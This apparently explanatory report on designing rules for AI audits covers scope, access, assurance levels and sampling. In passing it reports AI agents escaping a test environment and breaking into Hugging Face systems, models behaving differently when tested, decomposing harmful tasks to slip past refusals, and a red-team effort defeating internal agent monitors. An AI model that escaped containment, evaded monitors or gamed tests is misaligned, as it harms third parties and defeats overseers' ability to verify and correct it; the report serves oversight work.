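# Setting rules for AI audits: scope, access, independence, funding, accreditation and disclosure

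## What an AI audit is and which parts of it rules can fix

An AI audit is an outside check of whether an artificial intelligence system, or the company behind it, meets stated criteria. The practice borrows from older ones such as financial audits, toy testing and nursing home inspections. Early AI audits mostly concerned software that sorts people, such as hiring tools and face recognition. More recent proposals also cover the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some audits are voluntary, but New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and Illinois enacted an audit mandate for the largest AI developers in 2026.

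An audit has six parts: an auditee, an auditor, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a user of that conclusion. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a US farm that wants to label its produce organic must satisfy an accredited certifier. The farm is the auditee and the certifier is the auditor. The criteria come from the national organic standard, and the evidence comes from the farm's premises and records. The certifier decides whether the farm meets the standard, and the user of that conclusion is a shopper who will never visit the farm. With AI, the auditee might be a model developer, the evidence might be test results, logs and staff interviews, and the user might be a regulator, an insurer or a hospital considering buying the system.

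*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) similarly defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation that usually tests compliance with predefined standards. Much of the difficulty with AI is that many of the things people want from a system, such as fairness, have no standard that everyone accepts, whereas organic certifiers have an agreed one.

### First, second and third parties

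Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the company. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff check its products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks a supplier against the contract between them. A public agency might do this before it buys a face-recognition system. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the company applies stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on.

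*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) uses these terms differently. It counts any contractor the company hires as a second party and reserves "third-party" for people with no contractual tie to the company. This difference caused a public dispute over pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates. The company funded an academic audit of its product, several of its employees co-wrote the paper, and it marketed the work as a third-party audit. Many researchers in the field objected in an open letter.

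The broader usage of "third party" works better for writing rules. US law requires public companies to hire their own financial auditors, and Raji and colleagues class those auditors as third parties. A definition that excluded them would obscure the important question of how much the fee influences their judgment.

Journalists and academics who investigate a system without the company's cooperation are harder to classify. The news organisation ProPublica showed in 2016 that a score for predicting reoffending more often wrongly flagged Black defendants than white ones as likely to reoffend. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call that an audit, but Raji and colleagues call such work third-party oversight and note that it does not conventionally count as auditing. A law that gives access only to "auditors" may therefore leave out the people who made some of the best-known discoveries.

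### Evaluations, red teams and impact assessments

People often use "audit" interchangeably with the names of three neighbouring activities, a habit that Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, blames for mismatched expectations.

A model evaluation measures something, such as how often a chatbot invents a citation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation as one of two ingredients of an audit. The other is verification, which means confirming a particular claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. To get from a score to an audit conclusion, someone must also decide what score is acceptable, preferably before the test, and someone other than the developer must vouch for the result.

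In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to make it misbehave. Bogen points out that this can be done either to discover unforeseen harms or to test whether a particular safeguard holds. Discovering harms calls for a wide mix of testers who can try whatever they like, while testing a safeguard may work better with specialists and a fixed protocol. An audit can use the results of either exercise, but a list of successful attacks does not show whether the system meets a standard.

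An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit. It covers how a system might affect people and what trade-offs its makers accepted. Raji and colleagues observe that the organisation being assessed usually does the assessment itself.

Much of what is called AI auditing falls short of older expectations for audits. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take three conditions from aerospace: the auditor is external and independent, the process follows a standard so that others can trace it, and the evidence comes from the same level as the requirement. Under the last condition, a claim about a whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about AI audits that look at how the parts of a system work together. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one.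 The searches ended in November 2024 and the 58 documents concern only this kind of audit, so the figure is weak evidence about the field today, but it does show how loosely authors were using the word "audit".

### Why bring in outsiders, and how that can backfire

AI developers already publish reports on their own models, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why these are not enough. People who work closely together share blind spots, and a company that wants to release its product may press its safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early. Publishing more would not solve this, since many of the important details are confidential for good reason and require expertise to interpret. An auditor can read these details in confidence and publish a conclusion.

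There is some evidence that outsiders can find problems in AI models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But these institutes are public bodies, whereas Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors under public oversight. Several of them also work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the matter.

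The main objection is that independent audits may not be possible until someone has settled the criteria. Commenters disagreed about this when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, consulted the public on AI accountability. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) nonetheless recommended compulsory audits for high-risk systems. The agency wrote that auditors should at least be able to validate a company's claims about performance, limitations and governance. That is a reasonable partial answer, because a company's own claims can serve as criteria until better ones exist, but it leaves the company free to claim very little. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that external audits are better than internal ones but still need credible standards, and that standards from the industry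 itself lack credibility.

A weak audit may be worse than no audit if it gives false comfort. Goodman and Trehu (2023) coined the term "audit-washing" for this in *Algorithmic Auditing*, by analogy with greenwashing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, an earlier version of their argument, contains two cases.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtains an outside assessment. One assessment of Google suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period in cases suggesting, among other things, that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Assessments of this kind measure a company against its own goals, so a clean result is much less informative than it looks.

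The other case is Facebook's civil rights audit, where the auditors' independence alone was not enough to make the audit effective. Their 89-page report of July 2020 described some of the company's decisions as significant setbacks for civil rights. But they had no predetermined standard to apply, and nothing obliged Facebook to act. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would not make every change they called for.

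### The elements a rule can settle

The usual breakdown of an audit rule comes from Raji and colleagues, who in 2022 compared thirteen audit programmes, mostly American, including financial audits, toy testing, checks on greenhouse gas reports and nursing-home inspections. They recorded how each programme picks its targets, who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, whether the auditor needs accreditation and what happens to the findings. Their comparison yields six elements of a rule for AI audits, and their examples show what can go wrong when a rule does not specify one of them.

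- Scope is what the auditor examines, and against what. A company that sets it alone can choose something small: the audit of HireVue, which sells interviewing software, covered the documentation for just one of its candidate assessments.
- Access is what the auditor may see. Without a right to it the auditor depends on management, and a study of labour audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers traced missed violations partly to managers who had screened the information and interviews beforehand.
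- Independence is freedom from ties that could bend the auditor's judgment. Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees as well as audit fees from the energy company Enron, and many people think that the fear of losing them contributed to Enron's false accounts.
- Selection and funding settle who picks the auditor and who pays. Car owners who can choose their own inspector favour lenient ones, so inspectors compete to be lenient.
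- Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditing organisation is competent and impartial. Where nobody demands it, anyone can sell an audit, and companies can shop around for an easy one.
- Disclosure is what outsiders get to read. HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see its audit report, while critics accused it of misrepresenting the results.

All thirteen programmes gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outside investigators of AI mostly lacked. Every programme in which the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor had an accreditation scheme. Only a minority required auditors to rotate between clients. The comparison shows what other sectors settled on, but not whether it works, and the authors concede that their survey is selective. They also warn that the elements may depend on one another, so access may matter only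 if the auditor is also independent. They argue that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a first-party one if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards.

### The instruments that fix them

Rule-makers have six kinds of instrument for settling these elements. Most of the examples here come from Raji and colleagues.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What makes it bind | Example |
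|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Courts and penalties | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which US public companies must hire independent auditors every year |
| Regulation | A public agency, using powers from a statute | The force of that statute | California's rules on yearly outside checks of greenhouse gas reports |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nothing by itself; a law or contract has to cite it | ISO 19011, international guidance on auditing management systems |
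| Accreditation scheme | A public agency or a private accreditation body | The threat of losing accreditation, where the law or customers insist on it | Food safety auditing, where the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation |
| Professional code | A professional association | Discipline of members, and courts or regulators that adopt the code | The auditing standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants |
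| Contract | The auditor and the company, or the company and its customer | Contract law, between the parties only | Agreements that give outside evaluators access to an AI model |

(In the European Union, confusingly, a "regulation" is itself a law of the statutory kind. The EU's AI Act is one.)

The instruments differ in how binding they are and how easily their authors can revise them. A legislature may take years to amend a statute, whereas ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) are already in their fourth edition, but no one has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. Rule-makers therefore combine instruments. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left detailed auditing rules to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board sets auditing standards for public companies, inspects audit firms and disciplines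 them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. Lawmakers can also encourage audits by making them a condition of immunity from liability, as Goodman and Trehu note.

A statute may regulate one element of an audit but not a related one. New York's hiring law defines an independent auditor but sets no minimum standard for the quality of the evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a modest change to the law's wording to add one.

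Developers and evaluators settle by contract whatever the other instruments leave open. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluations of leading AI models in December 2025 typically ran under confidential, one-off contracts, and developers could substantially influence the evaluations' timing, scope and publication. Developers have more bargaining power because they hold the systems that evaluators need to see. The Illinois mandate and two California laws on who may audit move some of these choices out of private contracts.

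### What auditors wanted in 2022

Before most of these laws existed, Costanza-Chock and colleagues studied who was auditing AI and what they wanted from lawmakers. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and collected 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had worked on an audit. The rest were mostly researchers and advocates, and most respondents lived in the United States. Their enthusiasm for compulsory audits is to be expected, because they were already interested in auditing and some stood to gain business from a mandate.

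Ninety-five per cent of respondents wanted the law to require audits, 53 per cent only for high-stakes systems and 42 per cent for all systems. Eighty-two per cent wanted disclosure of results to be compulsory, though some would publish everything, including code, and others only key metrics. But of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several of the others cited client confidentiality. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the audited company never made.

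Respondents ranked accreditation near the bottom of the thirteen regulatory options, whereas Raji and colleagues read the evidence from other sectors as strongly in its favour. The two positions are closer than this suggests. Costanza-Chock and colleagues accept that accreditation might help against careless auditors, but they fear that it would become a rubber stamp or lock out journalists and community groups. Raji and colleagues want certification to extend to those groups.

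Respondents also split almost evenly over whether the law should define an audit, with 47 per cent wanting an explicit definition and 53 per cent wanting only standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, worried that a bare requirement for "audits" would attract a rush of disingenuous businesses. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm had audited HireVue, worried that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly.

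## Setting the scope: what is examined, against what, and how surely

Someone drafting an audit rule must choose four things about scope: which unit the auditor examines, which risks count, which criteria apply, and how sure the auditor must be. If the rule doesn't specify these, the auditor and the company settle them by contract, and the company usually has more bargaining power.

An inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had this kind of scope. AI agents in internal testing at the company had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand.

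### A model, a system or a whole company

A model is the trained network on its own. A deployed system is the model plus everything the developer has built around it, such as hidden instructions, filters, monitoring and access to tools like web search. The company includes every model and system, even those only staff use, along with the computing hardware and the people who decide what to train and release.

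A model is the easiest of these to audit, because the auditor can keep one version unchanged and repeat the same tests on it. But Brundage and colleagues argue that the main unit of an audit should be the whole company, because an auditor can be right about the part examined and still mislead people about the company's overall risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

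Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. A developer may run previews for partners, custom versions for particular customers and research models with wide permissions alongside its public chatbot. The Hugging Face break-in involved OpenAI's internal models, which an audit of only the company's public products would not have covered.

Configuration drift happens when the settings around a model change after the audit. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in March and finds that its filters block requests for help with hacking. In April the developer loosens a filter to reduce false alarms and connects the chatbot to a new tool. The model is the same, but the March finding may no longer hold. Findings may also not apply to the public version if the auditor tested a trial version with different settings.

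An audit of the model alone can be too lenient, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help with it when other software lets it carry out a long task in many small steps, none of which looks alarming. Such an audit can also be too harsh, because strong controls may keep the risk low even if the model has worrying tendencies.

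The last form is a mismatch between security boundaries. A company may guard its public interface well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but store its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) much less carefully. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

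To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance alongside its models and systems. Records of how a company used its computing power, for instance, may reveal a large undisclosed training run. Some evaluators are also broadening their scope. The *November 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole instead of for each model.

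Auditing a larger unit spreads the auditor's time over more material and relies more on evidence about procedures, which is indirect. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built an assessment method that covers both how an organisation develops an AI system and what the system does. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency. They accept that good procedures tend to produce better systems, but say that their method does not establish this and that doing so would take long studies across many fields. An auditor therefore still has to test the system itself, even when the documentation of procedures is excellent.

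A rule can allow an audit of a single system if the auditor must list what was left out and state what would have to be true for the finding to apply to the whole company. This requirement adds little work and shows readers which parts of the company's portfolio the audit did not examine.

### Which risks count

Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development
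- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent that permanently deletes important files
- failures of information security, such as theft of model weights or customer data
- harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

Existing rules cover these four categories unevenly. In their comparison, company policies fully cover only information security. The California and New York laws on advanced AI leave out the fourth category, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers it partly and the other three fully. A thorough audit of compliance with the California law could therefore leave out a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers.

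They checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those whose harm was not very significant. This is a useful check, but past incidents cannot show whether the list covers harms that have not happened yet. The list also deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as the loss of skills as people rely on machines to think for them. That seems right for an audit, because an auditor could hardly trace such changes to one company's conduct.

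Auditors have limited time, so someone has to decide which harms they should examine, and that choice is partly political. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public.

The drafter must also decide whether an audit covers present risks, future risks or both. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between auditing whether a company handles its current risks adequately and auditing whether it is on track to handle later ones. He worries that current risks may stay small until shortly before they become severe, so a run of clean audits of current risks would give little warning. But judging preparedness requires contentious assumptions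 about where the technology is going. A rule that covers both should require two separate conclusions, so that a dispute about the forecast does not discredit the finding about present risks.

### Three kinds of criteria

An auditor can measure a company against its own policy, against duties in a statute, or against a standard that someone else has written.

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Auditing a developer against its own framework has advantages. The auditor can start at once, the criteria fit the company's systems, and the company cannot complain that it did not know the rules. The audit can also catch broken promises, which matter to anyone who relied on them.

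A company with a weak policy can easily pass an audit against it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes several frameworks on outside testing. Anthropic's provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for independent evaluation "when available and feasible". An auditor would struggle to find a breach of either commitment, because a company that had never invited an outsider could answer that doing so had never been appropriate or feasible. A rival that had promised outside tests of every model would fail after missing one, even though it had done far more outside testing. Such results are not comparable between companies, and they give each company a reason to weaken its policy before the next audit.

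One remedy is to assess the policy itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this for twelve companies, using 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. An assessment like this can expose a weak policy, but staff may ignore even an excellent one, so a full audit also has to check whether the company follows its policy.

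Statutory duties apply equally to every company that the law covers, and a regulator can enforce them. Illinois has chosen to audit against such duties, requiring auditors to identify material deviations from the statute's requirements, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary. The weakness is that a company can comply with a statute that has gaps. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this duty. An auditor checking compliance with the reporting rule would therefore have found no violation.

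Auditing against a statute may also mean auditing against the company's own policy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to verify what they claim. A good argument for this approach is that AI changes quickly, and legislators who set detailed requirements too early may lock in ones that do not work. But complying with the law can then mean little more than complying with what the company wrote, unless the law also sets a minimum for the policy's content.

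An external standard avoids both problems in principle, since the company does not write it and its authors can revise it fairly quickly. But no adequate one exists. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no criteria for auditing advanced AI that were both generally accepted and detailed enough to use. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, had already produced a standard called AEF-1, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes it as a voluntary checklist on evaluators' independence, access and transparency. AEF-1 does not specify how safe an AI system has to be.

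Until better standards exist, a drafter can combine the three. The statute can set a minimum, the company can be held to its own policy wherever that is stricter, and the auditor can report separately on how the policy compares with good practice elsewhere. Only this comparison depends on judgement that the company could reasonably dispute, so it is safer to attach penalties to the other two parts.

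### Narrow questions and broad ones

A narrow audit answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company ran the tests its policy requires before releasing a particular model. Two competent auditors should reach the same answer. The company knows what evidence to prepare, a regulator can act on a "no", and the work is cheap enough to repeat. A fixed question also protects the auditor from pressure by leaving less room to soften the conclusion.

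But an auditor who asks only set questions will find only the failures that the writer of those questions anticipated. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let companies keep their commitments in form but not in substance. For example, all the tests may have been run, but on a version of the model that was easier to control than the released one. In a broad audit, the auditor can follow up anything suspicious, but the conclusion depends more on the auditor's judgement. This makes companies harder to compare and the result easier for a company to contest.

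The best evidence so far suggests that an audit's subject can be narrow if its question is open-ended. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An auditor working from a checklist would presumably have confirmed that monitoring was in place without finding them.

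Broad audits also require two kinds of work. Buck distinguishes generating facts, for instance by attacking a safeguard to see whether it breaks, from analysing evidence to judge how much risk remains. These tasks require different skills, and Buck doubts that the same organisation should always do both, criticising Brundage and colleagues, among others, for conflating them. Their proposal partly addresses this objection because it lets a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the overall conclusion.

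A reasonable rule would require every auditor to answer a short list of yes-or-no questions and give the auditor the right to extend the inquiry when something unexpected turns up. No one has described such a right for the seven questions at OpenAI, and a fixed list suits an incident particularly poorly when its causes are still unknown.

### Assurance levels

Two audits of the same company against the same criteria can justify very different degrees of confidence. Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor makes enquiries and does some checks, then typically reports that nothing came to light to suggest a problem. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that the accounts or controls meet the criteria. Reasonable assurance is still not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues note that financial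 auditing has long had an "expectations gap", because the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less.

For AI, they propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures are estimates given "with very high uncertainty", and the readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness | Estimated cost |
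|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents about that system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Feasible already, with early pilots complete | $300,000 to $600,000 |
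| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; computing records; safety documents; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
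| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The largest practical difference is between the bottom two levels. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and can positively confirm, for example, that the company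 followed its release procedure. Neither level can exclude deliberate deception, so a rule meant to protect the public from dishonest companies would need at least AAL-3.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The right level is higher when a mistaken conclusion could do more harm and when the company has more incentive to cut corners. Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle at AAL-2. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with yearly revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law. Protecting confidential information and finding enough qualified people are harder problems.

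No developer appears to have published an audit labelled AAL-2 by early December 2026, although such audits were forecast to be feasible by the middle of the year. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes the access and breadth required at AAL-2 and above as the most expansive in the literature it surveys.

The nearest equivalents are METR's three weeks at Anthropic and the six-day inquiry at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research. In both cases, the evaluators worked with a company's internal systems or records in a way that AAL-1 does not require. But each engagement covered one narrow area, whereas AAL-2 calls for months of work across several departments. Charnock and colleagues add that the OpenAI team could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The team also had so much material that it had to hand much of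 the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

More audits are planned, but nobody has announced their assurance levels. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentioned plans for pilot audits by AVERI, a think tank that promotes the auditing of advanced AI. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its pledge to "hire an external auditor" even if the engagement fell well below AAL-1.

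### What a clean sample proves

Auditors rarely have time to read every record, so they draw a sample and use simple arithmetic to work out how much assurance they get if it contains no violations. Suppose a company's policy requires a person to review every alert about an AI agent's behaviour, and the company has 10,000 alerts on file from the past year. The auditor picks some at random and checks whether someone reviewed each one.

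If a fraction *p* of the records are deviations, each record picked has a chance of 1 − *p* of being in order. The chance that a sample of *n* records contains no deviation at all is therefore

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5 per cent of records deviate, the chance that a sample of 59 contains no deviations is 0.95^59, or about 0.0485. An auditor would therefore see a clean sample less than one time in twenty if the true rate were 5 per cent or higher, which is what it means to have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the auditor needs 299 clean records, because 0.99^299 is also just under 0.05. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean records.

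An auditor who finds one deviation and still wants 95 per cent confidence that the deviation rate is below 5 per cent needs a sample of 93 instead of 59. The rule or the audit plan should fix in advance how far the auditor may enlarge a sample after a bad result, since otherwise it would be tempting to keep drawing records until the sample passed.

The result could still mean that nobody reviewed almost 500 of 10,000 alerts, a rate just below 5 per cent. This may be tolerable for routine paperwork, but not where one missed alert could be the start of a break-in. The auditor would need about 30,000 clean records, three times as many as the company has, to show that fewer than one record in 10,000 is a deviation. For rare and serious failures, it is better to examine every high-risk case, or to set off a false alarm deliberately and see whether anyone responds.

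All of this assumes that the auditor draws at random from a complete set of genuine records. Suppose that 800 of the 10,000 alerts (8 per cent) went unreviewed. A random sample of 59 would include none of them less than 1 per cent of the time. But if managers delete those 800 records before the auditor arrives, no sample from the remaining 9,200 will contain an unreviewed alert, however large it is. The formula then applies only to the records that the company chose to keep. The result is equally unreliable if managers select the sample themselves or fill in missing reviews the night before.

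The auditor can guard against this by checking that the set is complete, for example by comparing the number of alerts on file with a count from a separate system that the managers cannot edit. AAL-2 audits provide only partial protection. As Brundage and colleagues describe them, the auditor still assumes that the areas sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

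If a model gives no harmful answers to 299 test questions, the 1 per cent limit applies only to questions drawn from the same source as the test. It does not cover an attacker who tries thousands of unusual phrasings and needs only one to work. It also does not hold if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the developer passes off other answers as the model's own. Goyal and colleagues simulated this kind of substitution with 1,500 small models and found that access to a model's internals was decisive for catching it.

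### Which deviations matter

Almost any thorough audit will turn up some deviations, and a reader needs to know which are serious. Auditors call a deviation material if it is serious enough to change a reader's judgement. Financial auditors often start with a numerical threshold, such as 5 per cent of yearly profit, and adjust it for the circumstances. A small false entry may still be material if it hides a crime or turns a loss into a profit.

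AI auditing has no common unit like money for comparing failures. A company might publish ten documents a week late and skip one dangerous-capability test before releasing its most powerful model. Almost any reader would care more about the missing test, even though a simple count would make the late documents the larger failure. A percentage threshold therefore suits large numbers of similar records, such as the alerts above, though choosing a limit of 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent is itself a decision about materiality. For safeguards against severe harm, a single failure may be material.

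If a law requires auditors to report "material" deviations but doesn't define the word, each auditor will set its own threshold, and a company can look for an auditor whose threshold is high. The law could instead list failures that always count as material, such as releasing a model without a required test, giving the auditor false information, or leaving a known serious vulnerability open past a deadline. The auditor would decide whether any other deviation is material and explain that judgement in the report.

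### How long a finding lasts

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as its configuration drifts. This matters because readers of an AI audit mostly want to know about the system they are using today. A financial audit's conclusion does not go out of date in this way, because it covers a year that has already ended.

They suggest matching how often something is checked to how fast it changes. Governance, safety culture and security arrangements change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year is enough. Each training run, new release or serious incident should trigger its own review. The fastest-changing elements, such as filter settings and the behaviour of the public interface, need automated monitoring that alerts the auditor when they move outside agreed limits. A rule that requires only an annual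 audit is therefore suitable only for the slow-changing elements.

Charnock and colleagues go further for developers' use of AI inside their own companies. They want evaluators to work there continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after major events, as an interim step but not as an equivalent. Continuous work lets evaluators see whether a company's fixes hold up. It also takes more of the staff's time, exposes more trade secrets and, one might add, gives evaluators longer to grow friendly with the people they are checking.

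However often audits take place, auditors can attach expiry conditions to each finding. In what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, the auditor names the model version, safety settings and form of release that the conclusion covers, and specifies which changes would be material. When such a change occurs, the certificate is downgraded or suspended until someone has reviewed it. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must seek an amendment to its approval.

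It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should void its certificate, and there is no consensus on this. If every adjustment to a filter did so, no company would hold a certificate for long. But a rule that counted only new model versions would miss changes to filters and tools, which often matter more. A time limit is a sensible backstop because small changes can add up even if none would void the certificate alone. It also allows for progress in testing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even an unchanged system may deserve a fresh audit once better tests exist.

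## Giving the auditor access to models, records and staff

A well-chosen scope is of little use if the auditor cannot see the evidence. In the six-day inquiry at OpenAI, for example, the investigators had an agreed list of questions but could not query the model involved. Audit rules therefore have to specify what the company must show the auditor and what happens if it refuses.

### What each kind of access can show

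*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes its main terms from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, such as the probability the model gave each word it might have produced. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The paper adds "outside-the-box" access for information about how the company built and runs the system. The table splits this into documents, computing records and staff.

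| Access | A claim that needs it | Why the claim is hard to check otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The chatbot refuses requests to write malicious software | Documents only describe the intended behaviour |
| Grey-box | The chance of one particular harmful answer is below 1 in 100,000 | Queries alone would rarely turn up something so rare |
| White-box | The model does not register a user's political views | Fair answers to test questions may not carry over to other questions |
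| Documents and data | The company disclosed all its safety test results, including bad ones | The model's outputs do not show which tests the company ran |
| Computing records | There was no large undisclosed training run | An auditor cannot query a model without knowing that it exists |
| Staff | Employees can delay a release over a safety concern | A written procedure may exist without anyone using it |

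According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. But queries can reveal failures without ruling out others. The auditor also needs the right version of the model. If the public version refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the auditor cannot tell whether it is unable to or has only been trained to refuse. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse, can show which is true.

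Grey-box access helps most with rare events. Suppose a model asked to approve a suspicious payment must answer "yes" or "no", and it wrongly answers "yes" once in 100,000 times. An auditor who can only send queries would need about 300,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once, but one who can also see the word probabilities can read the error rate from a single query.

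White-box access lets the auditor look for the causes of behaviour. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. A company might claim that its chatbot treats liberals and conservatives alike. An auditor who can only query the model can compare its answers to some sample questions. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will treat the two groups alike on untested questions, although a better program might still succeed. The auditor can also use white-box access to calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them.

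Most of the evidence for white-box audits still comes from research on openly available models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found no example of outside evaluators trying a white-box audit on a closed commercial model. Methods for interpreting activations are also imperfect. A rule could reasonably require white-box access only for claims that depend on it.

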